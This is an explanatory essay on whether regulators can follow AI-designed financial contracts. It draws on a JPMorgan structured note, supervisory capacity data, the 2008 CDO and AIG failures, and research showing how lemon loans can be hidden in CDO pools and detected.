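# AI-designed contracts and financial instruments, and whether regulators can understand them

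## What would it mean for contracts to exceed regulators' understanding?

A financial contract sets out who pays whom, how much, when and on what conditions. Designing an unusual one has long meant paying lawyers, traders and mathematicians, which has limited how many exist. That limit is loosening because AI systems now do part of the drafting, checking and pricing. Regulators have to judge whether such contracts endanger savers, banks or markets, and they still rely mostly on human staff, so cheaper design may produce more complexity than they can follow. Nobody has traced a financial crisis to an AI-designed instrument, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from earlier episodes of complex finance and automated trading, from the theory of why some contracts are hard to check, and from tests of what AI tools can do.

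### One note, from design to sale

In June 2026 the US bank JPMorgan Chase offered the public a security of a fairly ordinary complicated kind. JPMorgan Chase's *Contingent Interest Notes* (2026), the preliminary document for the offering, gives the terms. A buyer pays $1,000. On 36 monthly dates over the next three years the bank looks at three indices of US-listed shares: the S&P 500, a Nasdaq technology index and the Russell 2000, which covers smaller companies. If all three stand at 70% or more of their starting levels, the buyer receives at least $8.4167 for that month, a rate of 10.10% a year. If any one of them stands lower, the buyer receives nothing for that month. At the end the weakest index alone decides how much of the $1,000 comes back. Write *m* for the lowest of the three ratios of final level to starting level. Then:

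- repayment = $1,000, if *m* is 0.70 or more;
- repayment = $1,000 × *m*, if *m* is below 0.70.

The payout drops sharply if the weakest of the three indices finishes below 70% of its starting level. At exactly 70%, the buyer gets the full $1,000 back plus a final interest payment. At 69.9%, the buyer gets $699, even if the other two indices have risen strongly.

An *instrument* is any contract that gives one party a financial claim on another, such as a loan, a share or a bond. A *derivative* is a contract whose payments depend on the price or performance of something else. The JPMorgan security is a *structured note*, a debt security whose return follows a formula tied to shares, indices or other assets. The two lines above are the core of its *payoff formula*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, explains in its *Investor Bulletin*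 that every structured note has two components, a bond and an embedded derivative. A *bespoke* instrument is one that a bank designs for one buyer or a small group.

JPMorgan Chase values its note in the same two parts. It prices the debt at an internal funding rate and takes the value of the derivative from its affiliates' models. On June 9 the sum came to about $980.40 for each $1,000 of notes. The remaining $20 or so covers sales commissions, the cost of hedging (trades that offset what the bank may owe), the profit the bank hopes to make on that hedging, and any platform fees. The bank says other models could give a higher or lower value.

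Numerix's *Why structured products are evolving*, a page from a company that sells software for this market, lists risk management, documentation and years of servicing as steps that follow design and pricing. It reports that AI is starting to help with documents and pricing. Brokers sell the notes, largely to individuals. The legal issuer in this case is a JPMorgan subsidiary that only issues and administers securities, so a buyer depends in practice on the parent bank's guarantee. No exchange lists the note, so a holder who wants to sell early depends on JPMorgan's brokerage arm being willing to bid for it.

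### Pools and tranches

The other large family of complex instruments is built from loans. In a *securitisation*, a lender sells a pool of loans to a separate legal entity, which raises the money to buy them by selling claims on the pool's payments. The entity is usually a *special-purpose entity*, a company or trust that exists to hold particular assets or carry out one transaction. JPMorgan's issuing subsidiary is similar, but its notes are backed by the parent's guarantee rather than a pool of loans.

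The claims on a pool are normally divided into *tranches*, which are ranked in the order they receive payments and absorb losses. Suppose a pool of $100 million in loans supports a senior tranche of $80 million, a middle one of $15 million and a junior one of $5 million. If the loans lose $8 million, the junior holders lose everything, the middle holders lose $3 million and the senior holders lose nothing. A buyer of the middle tranche therefore needs to know both the average default rate and how likely it is that many borrowers will default together. The loan documents do not contain that second number.

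Bankers can pool and tranche debt repeatedly. A *collateralised debt obligation* (CDO) is a pool of debt claims divided into tranches, and a *CDO-squared* is a CDO whose pool consists of tranches of other CDOs. Instruments like these were central to the financial crisis of 2008.

### What supervisors do all day

Financial supervisors authorise firms, collect data from them, examine them and intervene when something looks unsafe. Reading individual contracts is a small part of this work. The Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision*, the global minimum standard for overseeing banks, lists the tools a supervisor should use: analysis of accounts and business models, comparison of similar banks, review of governance and internal controls, stress tests, and assessments of whether capital and liquidity would hold up in a bad scenario. Supervisors also collect regular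 reports on exposures and concentrations, verify them through on-site examinations or outside experts, and can restrict a bank's activities or revoke its licence. The listed tools do not include reading contracts one by one. The closest task is in valuation, where the supervisor checks that a bank has sound controls over its pricing methods and can make the bank adjust imprudent figures.

Under the same standard, supervisors should respond when a bank restructures its activities to escape regulation. Such restructuring is a form of *regulatory arbitrage*, which means arranging a transaction so that a lighter rule applies even though the economic substance is the same.

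Securities regulators look more closely at the documents, but only at a sample of them. The cover of the JPMorgan note states that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved it. Amy Starr, who ran the SEC office that watched new kinds of securities, said in *Structured Products*, a 2015 speech, that her staff reviewed note filings "selectively". Banks had made about 870 such filings in a single month. She said the SEC is "not a merit regulator": it requires full and fair disclosure and does not decide whether an investment is good. Selective review still changed what issuers disclosed. After her office wrote to them in 2013, they began to print their own estimate of a note's value on the cover, which is why the JPMorgan cover shows the $980.40 figure.

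A current inquiry into a complex product focuses on how firms sell it. In May 2026 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that regulates US brokerage firms under SEC oversight, opened a review of "worst-of" notes, whose payout depends on the weakest of several assets. FINRA said in its announcement that some customers had lost large parts of their portfolios in concentrated holdings of complex products. Its letter to firms, *Concentrations in Non-Principal Protected “Worst-of” Structured Notes* (2026), makes eight requests, which cover written procedures, product categories, sales limits, automatic alerts, training, pay, conflicts of interest and what customers were told, but none is for an analysis of a note's clauses.

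### What a supervisor has to understand

A supervisor understands an instrument, for the purposes of the job, when it can predict who will lose how much, and in what conditions, well enough to act. Concluding that regulators already fail to understand most of what they oversee sets the standard too high.

Several paragraphs of the JPMorgan note's pricing supplement deal with tax treatment that the bank calls uncertain, and a supervisor concerned with the safety of banks or savers can mostly ignore them. The supervisor does need to know that buyers lose more than 30% of their money if any one of three indices ends more than 30% down in June 2029. It also needs to know how many people hold such notes, what share of their savings is in them, and whether the bank has hedged its side. Someone who read every clause of the supplement and the four longer documents behind it would still not know who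 holds the notes or in what amounts. FINRA's requests about concentration address the likely harm more directly than a close reading would.

Sometimes a single clause determines the loss, such as one that lets a lender demand cash immediately if a borrower's credit rating falls. Supervisors who rely only on firms' summaries will miss that clause unless whoever wrote the summary thought it was important. Someone therefore has to read some of the contracts, and the hard part is choosing which ones.

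Regulators also need legal authority to act. A disclosure regulator may see that a note is a poor investment but have no grounds to stop it if the documents are honest and complete. This limit is not absolute. Starr recalled that before the 2008 crisis, SEC staff objected to registered notes tied to credit events or hedge funds because issuers could not give buyers adequate information about how the payments would turn out.

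*Supervisory capacity* is the number of instruments and firms that a regulator can examine well enough to act on, given its staff, data, tools and legal powers. The BIS's *Core principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), a summary of the Basel standard by the Bank for International Settlements, names supervisory capacity as one reason rules may differ between countries, but gives no way to measure it. Staff is the easiest part to count. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that about 18% of SEC employees left in fiscal year 2025, and that roughly 4,000 remained in January 2026. The division that reviews corporate disclosures started that fiscal year with 429 people and lost 58. GAO also interviewed 61 employees, who were not a representative sample, and 33 of them said that the people who left had taken unique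 knowledge or specific expertise with them.

### Four ways to fall short

The simplest failure is a backlog, where the market issues instruments faster than regulators can review them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a regulator has 200 reviewers who each work 1,600 hours a year, and a proper review takes 8 hours. Together they have 320,000 hours, enough to review 40,000 instruments. That covers everything if the market issues 30,000 a year, but only about 13% if it issues 300,000. To review all 300,000, the regulator would need 1,500 reviewers or would have to cut each review to 64 minutes.

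The data company SRP counted 47,974 structured notes registered with the SEC in 2025, worth $153.9 billion, up from about 42,000 the year before. At the example's 8 hours each, reviewing them would occupy 240 full-time reviewers, more than half of the SEC's disclosure division as it stood before the departures. If Starr's figure of 8,733 for 2014 is comparable, the number has grown more than fivefold in eleven years. Growth in the first half of 2026 was 14.4% on SRP's count of the whole US market, and at that pace a tenfold rise would take about 17 years. The example's jump to 300,000 is an assumption about what cheap design might do, and the issuance data doesn't show it happening yet.

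The example also overstates the difficulty in one respect, because it treats every instrument as new. Most notes are variations on a template, so the number of notes is a poor measure of the number of new ideas. JPMorgan puts the general terms in a standing supplement and fills in indices, dates and percentages for each sale. A reviewer who knows the template may need only minutes to check a note.

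Understanding can also fail on a single instrument, however much time the reviewer has. The JPMorgan payoff can be described in a paragraph, but its value depends on how volatile three indices will be and how far they will fall together, and people have to estimate both. Even banks with specialist staff lose large sums by getting such estimates wrong. *Autocallables* are notes that repay early if an index reaches a set level. *Autocalls hit peak vega, where hedging costs mount*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that the French bank Natixis lost €260 million on its Korean autocallables in December 2018 after the local index fell 15% in a month. Banks' Asian desks had lost $300 million in a similar way in 2015. These losses suggest that a supervisor with fewer specialists and less data should not expect to do better by reading the contract more closely. They do not prove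 that the notes were beyond analysis, since a bank can knowingly take a bad risk.

Some instruments are simple individually but harmful together. In 2025 SRP counted 15,000 live products, originally worth $24.5 billion, that expose their holders to losses if Nvidia's share price falls below a set barrier. None of these contracts mentions the others. A dealer typically offsets such a product by holding some of the shares, and the number it needs can drop abruptly once the price passes the barrier. If many barriers are close together, many dealers sell at once. SRP has reported that this kind of hedging now drives sudden market moves and shortages of buyers.

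Checking every combination of instruments for this is not feasible. Among *n* instruments there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the 40,000 that the imaginary team can read form about 800 million. At one second per pair, the check would take more than two-thirds of the team's year. With 300,000 instruments there are 45 billion pairs, and harm may need three or more instruments to appear. Most pairs don't interact, though, and those that do are usually linked by a common factor, such as a share price, a lender or a source of cash. A supervisor who can add up all the Nvidia products by barrier level doesn't need to compare them in pairs. But the sum requires comparable data from every issuer, and someone has to think of calculating it.

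A supervisor who has read the contracts and added up the exposures can also be too slow. The JPMorgan note is tested only once a month, but the trades that hedge it take place in markets where programs buy and sell faster than a person can read an alert. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) offers a stylised model in which AI's effect on markets depends partly on how tightly the systems' decisions are tied to trade execution and how visible their behaviour is to supervisors. The model is untested, and Gong expects that AI agents, which carry out many-step tasks with limited human direction, will for now work mostly as supervised co-pilots for human decision-makers. Where people do let AI execute trades, a supervisor's understanding has to be built into limits and automatic halts before trading starts.

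## What happened when structured finance grew too complex to supervise?

In the best-known case of regulators losing track of complex instruments, supervisors had time to examine them. Banks built up their stock of mortgage securities over several years before 2007, wrote long prospectuses for them and sold them to institutions that employed analysts. The losses still surprised supervisors, and economists disagree about how much of that surprise was due to complexity.

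### How a mortgage became a CDO-squared

When a bank pools home loans and divides the pool into tranches, the senior tranche sells easily. Rating agencies, private firms such as Moody's that grade debt by its chance of default, usually give it their top grade, AAA. Lower tranches, with grades such as A or BBB, attract fewer buyers. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to explain the crisis, describes how bankers found a way to sell them. They collected the lower tranches of many mortgage deals in a CDO, divided the new pool into tranches, and obtained AAA ratings on most of it. The agencies accepted that the mortgage securities were unlikely to go bad at the same time.

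CDOs also had middle tranches that were hard to sell, and other CDOs became the main buyers. The commission describes one CDO, Kleros Real Estate Funding III, that bought part of an A-rated tranche of a Citigroup mortgage security, along with junior tranches of other mortgage securities. Most of the bonds Kleros issued were rated AAA. Other CDOs bought at least half of the rest, a practice that produced CDO-squareds.

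The investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert built the first rated CDO in the 1980s from the risky bonds of different companies. Later deals mixed mortgages with mobile-home loans, aircraft leases and mutual-fund fees. When several of those assets did badly, the industry blamed the mixture, arguing that no manager could be an expert in all of them, and turned to riskier home loans. The change removed much of the diversification that the ratings depended on.

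The people reading the contracts also changed. In the 1990s, bond insurers analysed mortgage deals before guaranteeing them, and insurance companies bought them. CDO managers later outbid these buyers, and the commission heard that most of the newcomers were derivatives specialists with no background in mortgages. One of them, Wing Chau, said he had relied on the rating agencies. Private scrutiny therefore weakened while regulators were counting on it.

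*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) cites Moody's figures showing that collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6% of all CDOs by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006, when banks issued $350 billion of them. Rating agencies kept up with the growing volume. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *FCIC Press Conference Transcript* (2011), Moody's rated 45,000 mortgage securities AAA between 2000 and 2007, including about 30 every working day in 2006. Bankers produced this volume using templates and spreadsheets, without AI.

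### How small errors grew

The arithmetic of tranches shows why so much depended on one number that nobody could observe. Coval and colleagues start with two bonds, each of which pays $1 or, with probability 10%, nothing. A bank pools them and sells two claims of $1. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. Write *p* for the chance that one bond defaults and *ρ* for the default correlation, which is 0 if the bonds default independently and 1 if they always default together. Then:

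- chance that the senior claim fails = *p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*) = 1% + 9% × *ρ*.

With no correlation, the senior claim fails 1% of the time, so two risky bonds have produced a fairly safe claim. It fails 1.9% of the time at a correlation of 0.1 and 2.8% at 0.2, and at a correlation of 1 it is as risky as either bond. A banker who assumed zero correlation when the true correlation was 0.1 would have sold a claim almost twice as likely to fail as the buyer believed, although the individual bonds would have looked the same in both cases.

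A second round of tranching makes the problem much worse. Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and a holder recovered half the money if it did. The junior tranche of each pool took the first 6% of losses, a middle tranche took the next 6%, and the senior tranche took anything beyond 12%. They then put the 40 middle tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it at the same points. They set the default correlation inside each pool at 20% for the starting ratings, and then raised it. Leaving out plus and minus signs, the ratings changed as follows:

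| Claim | Correlation 20% | Correlation 40% | Correlation 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior tranche of a CDO | AAA | A | BBB |
| Middle tranche of a CDO | BBB | BB | B |
| Senior tranche of the CDO-squared | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Middle tranche of the CDO-squared | AAA | B | C |

In the last row, doubling the correlation takes a security from the top grade to deep in "junk" territory, and at 60% correlation its expected payoff has fallen by a quarter. The ordinary senior tranche loses rating grades but hardly any of its expected payoff, so correlation did not ruin senior claims in general. Correlation changes which holders bear a pool's losses, but not the average loss.

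The middle tranches are fragile because they are thin. If half the money is recovered, each default costs a 100-bond pool 0.5% of its value, so a middle tranche is untouched after 12 defaults and worthless after 24. In a pool made entirely of such tranches, each tends to be either intact or wiped out, and the number wiped out is sensitive to modest errors about the original bonds. Raising each bond's chance of default from 5% to 10% halved the expected payoff of the CDO-squared's AAA middle tranche.

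The simulation treated the 40 pools as unrelated, an assumption that favored the bankers. But American mortgage pools all depended on American house prices, and many held loans made in the same year in the same places. Because mortgage securities are themselves tranches, a CDO made of them was in effect already a CDO-squared. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 such CDO tranches with AAA ratings in 2007, and the rating agencies later cut 27 of them to junk.

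### A billion pages

In his speech *Rethinking the financial network*, Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, estimated that a diligent investor would have had to read about 200 pages for a typical mortgage security, 30,300 for a CDO made of such securities, and 1,125,000,300 for a CDO-squared.

The last figure, which people still quote, is too high. Haldane's formula multiplies the 300 pages of a CDO prospectus by the 200 pages of each mortgage prospectus, where it ought to add them. An investor who reads every document once needs 300 pages for the CDO-squared itself and 30,300 for each of the 125 CDOs inside it:

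- 300 + 125 × 30,300 = 3,787,800 pages.

Even that assumes that no two CDOs hold the same security. If so, a CDO-squared could be backed by as many as 93.75 million mortgages, but the United States had only about 75 million owner-occupied homes. There must have been a lot of overlap, so the number of different pages was even smaller.

Even after the correction, there was too much for an investor to read. At two minutes a page, 3.8 million pages would take one person, working 1,600 hours a year, about 79 years. Reading them all would also have been a poor use of the time, because the documents did not include the most important number, which was how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell across the country. A supervisor could have made a rough guess at that number without reading any of the documents.

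### What supervisors could not see

Some of this opacity was the result of policy. In 2000 Congress passed a law that, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, banned federal and state governments from regulating *over-the-counter* derivatives, which two parties agree privately rather than on an exchange. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* describes the law as the most sweeping change to American derivatives rules since 1974.

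Regulators had asked for much of this. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* records that in 1999 a joint group of US financial regulators recommended excluding certain over-the-counter derivatives, because financial contracts are harder to manipulate than physical commodities. That was a reasonable argument about manipulation, but the problem in 2008 was whether the sellers could pay. To judge that, the authorities needed to know who had sold what to whom.

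For mortgage securities, supervisors relied on the rating agencies. Some investors could buy only highly rated debt, and some capital rules depended on ratings, so an AAA grade often took the place of a supervisor's own analysis. Coval and colleagues point out that Moody's, Fitch and Standard & Poor's rated CDOs with versions of the same statistical model, in which the user had to enter the correlation between defaults. The agencies were therefore all exposed to the same mistake, and a second agency's rating was a weaker check than it appeared.

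A rating also leaves out when losses will come, which bank supervisors badly want to know. It measures only how likely a loss is, or how large on average. Pooling debts removes the bad luck of individual borrowers but leaves the risk of a general slump. Two AAA securities can have the same chance of default even though one fails at random and the other fails only when every bank is already in difficulty. Senior CDO tranches were of the second kind, so regulators who treated them like AAA company bonds were equating two different risks.

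Separate entities that did not appear on banks' balance sheets held further exposures. Structured investment vehicles, for instance, borrowed for short periods and bought mostly AAA securities. Haldane said the authorities knew little about such vehicles before the crisis. They gathered data from one institution at a time, mainly banks, and had little information about the links between institutions. He compared this to judging an electricity grid from a list of power stations, with no map of the lines.

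Enron, an American energy trader, had already used separate entities to hide debt. Accounting rules let a company leave a special-purpose entity off its balance sheet if an independent outsider controlled it and put in equity worth at least 3% of the entity's assets. Enron also funded some of these entities with its own shares and used them to "hedge" its investments, an arrangement bound to fail if the shares and the investments fell together. In November 2001 the company admitted that one entity, Chewco, had never met the 3% test, and it restated its accounts back to 1997. It went bankrupt the next month. Enron had mentioned some of these dealings in footnotes to its published accounts, in language few readers could follow. The case is an imperfect guide to 2008 because it involved deception as well as complexity, while many of the people who built the structures that failed in 2008 believed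 in them.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that officials believed risk had been spread out when it was in fact concentrated in a few large institutions. In August 2008, a month before the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still trying to find out what exposures Lehman's derivatives contracts created. Traders, who knew no more than the officials did, believed Lehman was a party to about $5 trillion of credit default swaps. The market for these swaps froze when Lehman failed. By Haldane's account, the net payments on swaps that insured Lehman's own debt came to about $5 billion. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them gives some idea of how much of the fear came from not knowing who owed what.

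### AIG

A *credit default swap* is a derivative that works like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller covers the loss if the debt defaults. The insurance group AIG sold these swaps through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products. AIG's federal supervisor was the Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks and oversaw AIG because the group owned a small savings bank.

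Michael Finn, a regional director of that office, gave Congress the office's account in *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (2010), which put the swaps on CDOs at $80 billion. AIG had to pay only after losses on a portfolio passed a threshold, so it insured a layer that ranked above AAA. Until June 2007 the company's models showed a remote risk of loss even in the worst case. But the contracts obliged AIG to hand over cash as security well before any final loss was known. On September 15, 2008 the rating agencies downgraded AIG, which triggered demands for more cash than it had. The next day the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent it $85 billion. Federal aid authorised for the company eventually reached $182.3 billion, according to GAO's *Financial Crisis* (2011).

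The inquiry commission concluded, in a verdict that Insurance Journal (2011) printed in full, that the office lacked the capability to supervise a company of AIG's size and complexity, did not recognise the risks in the swaps, and did not understand that it was responsible for the whole group. Finn replied, in effect, that Congress had written the law to protect the savings bank, which had $1.1 billion of assets in a group with $1 trillion. He also said that the complexity of the swaps had "masked risks".

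Finn had a personal stake in that explanation, and his own chronology is evidence against it. His office's examination for 2005 had criticised the subsidiary's documentation of complex transactions and its stress tests. Early in 2007 the examiners recommended that AIG revisit its modelling assumptions because the market for subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) was getting worse. AIG had already decided in December 2005 to stop selling the swaps, after noticing that lending standards were slipping. Seeing these problems did not require understanding a CDO-squared. The examiners were right to worry, but they did not demand that AIG hold capital or cash reserves against the risk while there was still time.

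Part of AIG's cash shortage had a simple cause. Its insurance companies lent out securities in exchange for cash, most of which AIG had to return or renew every two weeks on average, and invested much of that cash in long-dated mortgage securities. The programme reached $90 billion. Funding long-term investments with short-term borrowing is an old mistake in banking, yet the insurers' own regulators had approved the investment agreements.

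### Were the more complex securities worse?

The best statistical evidence against complexity comes from ordinary mortgage securities. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2019), in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, asked whether the more complex deals turned out worse than simpler ones. An earlier draft, Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016), in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, sets out the method. They took private American deals from 1999 to 2007, left out CDOs, and collected five numbers for each:

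- the number of separate loan groups;
- the number of tranches;
- the pages in the prospectus supplement;
- the pages describing the loans;
- the pages describing how cash flows to each tranche.

The study combined the five measures into one index, with roughly equal weights, using a standard statistical technique called principal component analysis. The most complex deal had 68 tranches, 10 loan groups and a 391-page supplement. The study then compared each security's complexity with whether it had defaulted by August 2013, allowing for the year of issue.

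In the published version, AAA securities that were more complex by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) were 18% more likely to default, in relative terms. The draft estimated the increase at 17%, or about 6 percentage points, compared with an overall AAA default rate of 37%. The more complex securities did not have higher yields, so buyers earned no extra return for the added risk.

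The link between complexity and default stayed about as strong when Ghent and colleagues accounted for how the underlying loans performed, which suggests that bankers weren't simply using elaborate structures for bad loans. The researchers suspect that complicated payment rules let cash leak to the junior tranches while the loans were doing well, which left less for senior holders later. Issuers usually kept the most junior claim. The study cannot show that issuers planned this, and page counts are a crude measure of how hard a contract is to understand. Still, the result is hard to explain if professional buyers understood what they were buying.

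Other work suggests that buyers understood at least some of what a deal's structure revealed about its loans. Begley and Purnanandam (2016), in *Design of Financial Securities*, studied about 500,000 loans in deals from 2001, 2002 and 2005, and looked at the equity tranche, the bottom slice that takes the first loss. Sellers who know that their loans are good can afford to keep a larger one. In deals where this slice was larger than the median, the share of loans that fell behind was 1.8 percentage points lower than borrowers' visible characteristics predicted. The average rate was 28%. Buyers also paid more for the other tranches of those deals. The effect is small compared with the losses.

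### The case for blaming house prices

Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, argue that lenders and investors made the same honest mistake about house prices. Their strongest evidence is a 2005 report in which Lehman Brothers analysts estimated the losses on subprime pools under several paths for house prices. If prices fell 5% a year for three years, the analysts expected losses of about 17% of the pool, which was a good estimate of what such a fall would do. But they gave that path a probability of only 5%. They understood the securities well enough but misjudged the housing market.

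Foote and colleagues add that mortgage securities and CDOs had been around for decades without causing a disaster, and that investors had plenty of data on the loans. They also argue that if insiders had been using complexity to fool outsiders, the insiders should have come out ahead, but Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and other firms at the centre of the business had some of the largest losses. Those losses count heavily against the view that complexity was mainly a trick, but less against the view that it confused the people who created it. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a multi-billion-dollar holding of highly rated mortgage securities would not have caught his attention.

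Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, challenge the premise that AAA mortgage securities were disastrous. They gathered data on all American mortgage securities that private firms issued up to 2008 without a government-backed guarantee. By 2013, those rated AAA had lost an average of about 2.3% of their value to defaults, and the subprime AAA securities had lost less than that. Ghent and colleagues found that more than a third of their AAA securities defaulted, but they used a different sample and counted defaults instead of averaging losses. A count of defaults treats a security that fell slightly short the same as one that lost everything, so both findings can be right if most of the AAA securities that defaulted lost only a little.

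Ospina and Uhlig's result covers mortgage securities but not the CDOs built from them, where a second round of tranching caused harm. It also applies to investors who held the securities until 2013. A bank with $1 of capital for every $40 of assets is insolvent after a 2.5% loss on those assets, and one that borrows overnight can fail sooner because its lenders react to current market prices.

### How much does complexity explain?

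The inquiry commission split on the causes. PropertyCasualty360 (2011) reported that only six commissioners backed its conclusions. One dissenter, Peter Wallison, blamed government housing policy and said the inquiry had found no evidence that credit default swaps contributed significantly. Hennessey (2011) complained in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey* that the majority had listed bad events without identifying which were causes, and he dismissed derivatives unrelated to credit as a cause. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* takes a middle position, that derivatives dealing was not generally the direct source of firms' weakness but that the market was close to collapse before the government stepped in.

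Complexity probably had little to do with the bad loans themselves. Subprime lending grew openly from $96.8 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, while credit standards fell. The Federal Reserve had the power to set mortgage standards and did not use it. The commission rejected the idea that regulators generally lacked authority, and cited as another example the SEC's failure to demand more capital from investment banks. Better tools for reading contracts would not have made regulators more willing to act. Heavy borrowing then turned losses that patient investors could have absorbed into failures of large firms.

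Complexity mattered more at the next step, where it let bankers turn BBB tranches into AAA securities based on a correlation that nobody had measured. This kept money flowing to lenders after more careful buyers had left. Later, complexity made the losses hard to locate, so lenders pulled back from sound and unsound firms alike. It made the crisis larger and more frightening, but it was not the root cause.

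A supervisor in 2006 would have gained most from a list of the largest banks, insurers and off-balance-sheet vehicles, showing what each would lose, and how much cash each would have to find, if American house prices fell by a fifth. The list would have fitted on a few pages, but no US regulator had the job of compiling it.

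## Why can a contract be easy to write and hard to check?

Buyers of mortgage securities before 2008 lacked a number that no document contained. But even a short contract that includes all the information its readers need can be impossible to check in practice, because working out what its terms imply would take more computation than anyone can carry out.

### A contract that only its seller can price

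*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) gives a simple example, an imaginary contract that contains a 1,000-digit number. The contract pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors.

Multiplying two numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product. Multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 gives 39,888,977, but finding those two numbers from 39,888,977 takes a search, and at 1,000 digits the known methods would take an astronomical time. Suppose the seller multiplies two large primes and the product ends in 1. The primes might end in 3 and 7, or both might end in 9. If economists expect unemployment of about 3%, a contract based on the first pair is valuable and one based on the second is nearly worthless, yet the two contracts look alike. The seller,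 who chose the primes, can tell them apart.

Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a large quantum computer could do it quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported talk of unpublished AI results that might threaten encryption, much of which relies on factoring being hard. Without any such advance, a regulator could order the seller to hand over the factors and check them with one multiplication.

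No bank sells such a contract, but Arora and colleagues argue that something similar can happen with CDOs, which banks sold in large numbers.

### Lemons

Their argument starts from the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, which Arora, Barak and colleagues retell in a shorter article of the same title (2011). A working car is worth $1,000, one car in five is a worthless "lemon", and only the seller knows which is which. A car picked at random is worth $800 to a buyer, but the owner of a good car won't sell for that. Good cars leave the market, buyers realise that only lemons remain, and trade stops. Trade can resume if owners need cash badly enough to value a good car at $200 less than buyers do. That $200 gap is the *lemon cost* of the market.

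Tranching should lower this cost. In the article's example, a bank holds 100 mortgages that each pay $1 million or nothing, and buyers don't know whether the default rate is 10% or 15%. The whole pool is worth $90 million at the lower rate and $85 million at the higher one. The bank sells a senior claim on the first $80 million and keeps the junior claim on the rest. If defaults are independent, the senior claim is worth almost exactly $80 million at a 10% default rate and about $79.85 million at 15%. Uncertainty about the default rate now changes the value of what the buyer is getting by about $150,000 instead of $5 million. (The article gives the chance of full payment at the higher rate as 99.9%. The correct figure is about 93%, but most of the shortfalls are small.) Keeping the junior claim also signals that the bank trusts the loans.

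The economist Peter DeMarzo proved in 2005 that a CDO can nearly eliminate the lemon cost in this way. His proof covers a bank that puts all its loans into one pool. But a bank that sells many CDOs can use what it knows about the loans to decide which ones go into which pool.

### How to rig a pool in plain view

Arora and colleagues model such a bank as follows:

- The bank holds loans in *N* classes, such as loans made in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores.
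- Some classes are lemons, and every loan in them defaults. All other loans default with probability one half, independently of each other.
- The bank knows which classes are lemons. Buyers know only roughly how many there may be.
- The bank sorts the loans into *M* pools of *D* loans each, with no two loans in a pool from the same class, and publishes the complete list.
- Each pool backs a *binary CDO*, which pays a fixed sum if the number of defaults stays within a limit and nothing if it does not.

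When a pool breaches its limit, the bank keeps whatever the surviving loans pay, so it gains from failures. Take a pool of 100 loans that fails if more than 60 default, and replace 10 ordinary loans with lemons:

- chance of failure without lemons = chance of more than 60 heads in 100 coin tosses = 1.8%;
- chance of failure with 10 lemons = chance of more than 50 heads in 90 coin tosses = 12.3%.

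The expected number of defaults rises only from 50 to 55, but the pool becomes seven times as likely to fail. A few loans can have this effect because random variation in the number of defaults grows only with the square root of the pool's size. For the same reason, a block of about 1,000 voters can often swing an election in which a million others vote at random.

To see the effect on a whole portfolio, suppose the bank sells 1,000 such pools built from 1,000 classes, the numbers used in *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the research. Suppose also that 20 of the classes are lemons. Each class has 100 loans, so there are 2,000 lemon loans, an average of two per pool. Each pool promises $1 million, and each surviving loan pays $25,000.

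| Where the bank puts the lemons | Pools expected to fail | Buyers' expected loss due to lemons |
|---|---|---|
| There are no lemons | 17.6 | None |
| Spread at random | 28.2 | $10.6 million |
| 10 in each of 200 pools | 38.7 | $21.1 million |
| 20 in each of 100 pools | 61.4 | $43.8 million |

If the buyers had bought the loans directly, the lemons would have cost them $25 million. Honest pooling cuts that loss by more than half, while the most aggressive rigging raises it by three-quarters. For CDOs, Arora and colleagues define the lemon cost as the expected payoff without lemons minus the expected payoff when the lemons are placed where they hurt buyers most.

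### Looking for the trap

The buyers can see every loan in every pool, but they don't know which classes are lemons. They could check every group of 20 classes to see whether it turns up suspiciously often in some set of pools, but there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 classes from 1,000. A computer that checked a billion billion groups a second would need about 10¹⁶ years, nearly 800,000 times the age of the universe.

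A buyer may have a better method than trying everything, so that huge number doesn't prove the trap will stay hidden. In this example, the buyer can count how often each pair of loan classes appears in the same pool. When the bank sorts loans at random, any two classes appear together in about 10 of the 1,000 pools. When it packs 10 lemons into each of 200 pools, two lemon classes appear together in about 47. There are only 499,500 pairs, so a laptop could count them all in seconds, and the lemons would stand out.

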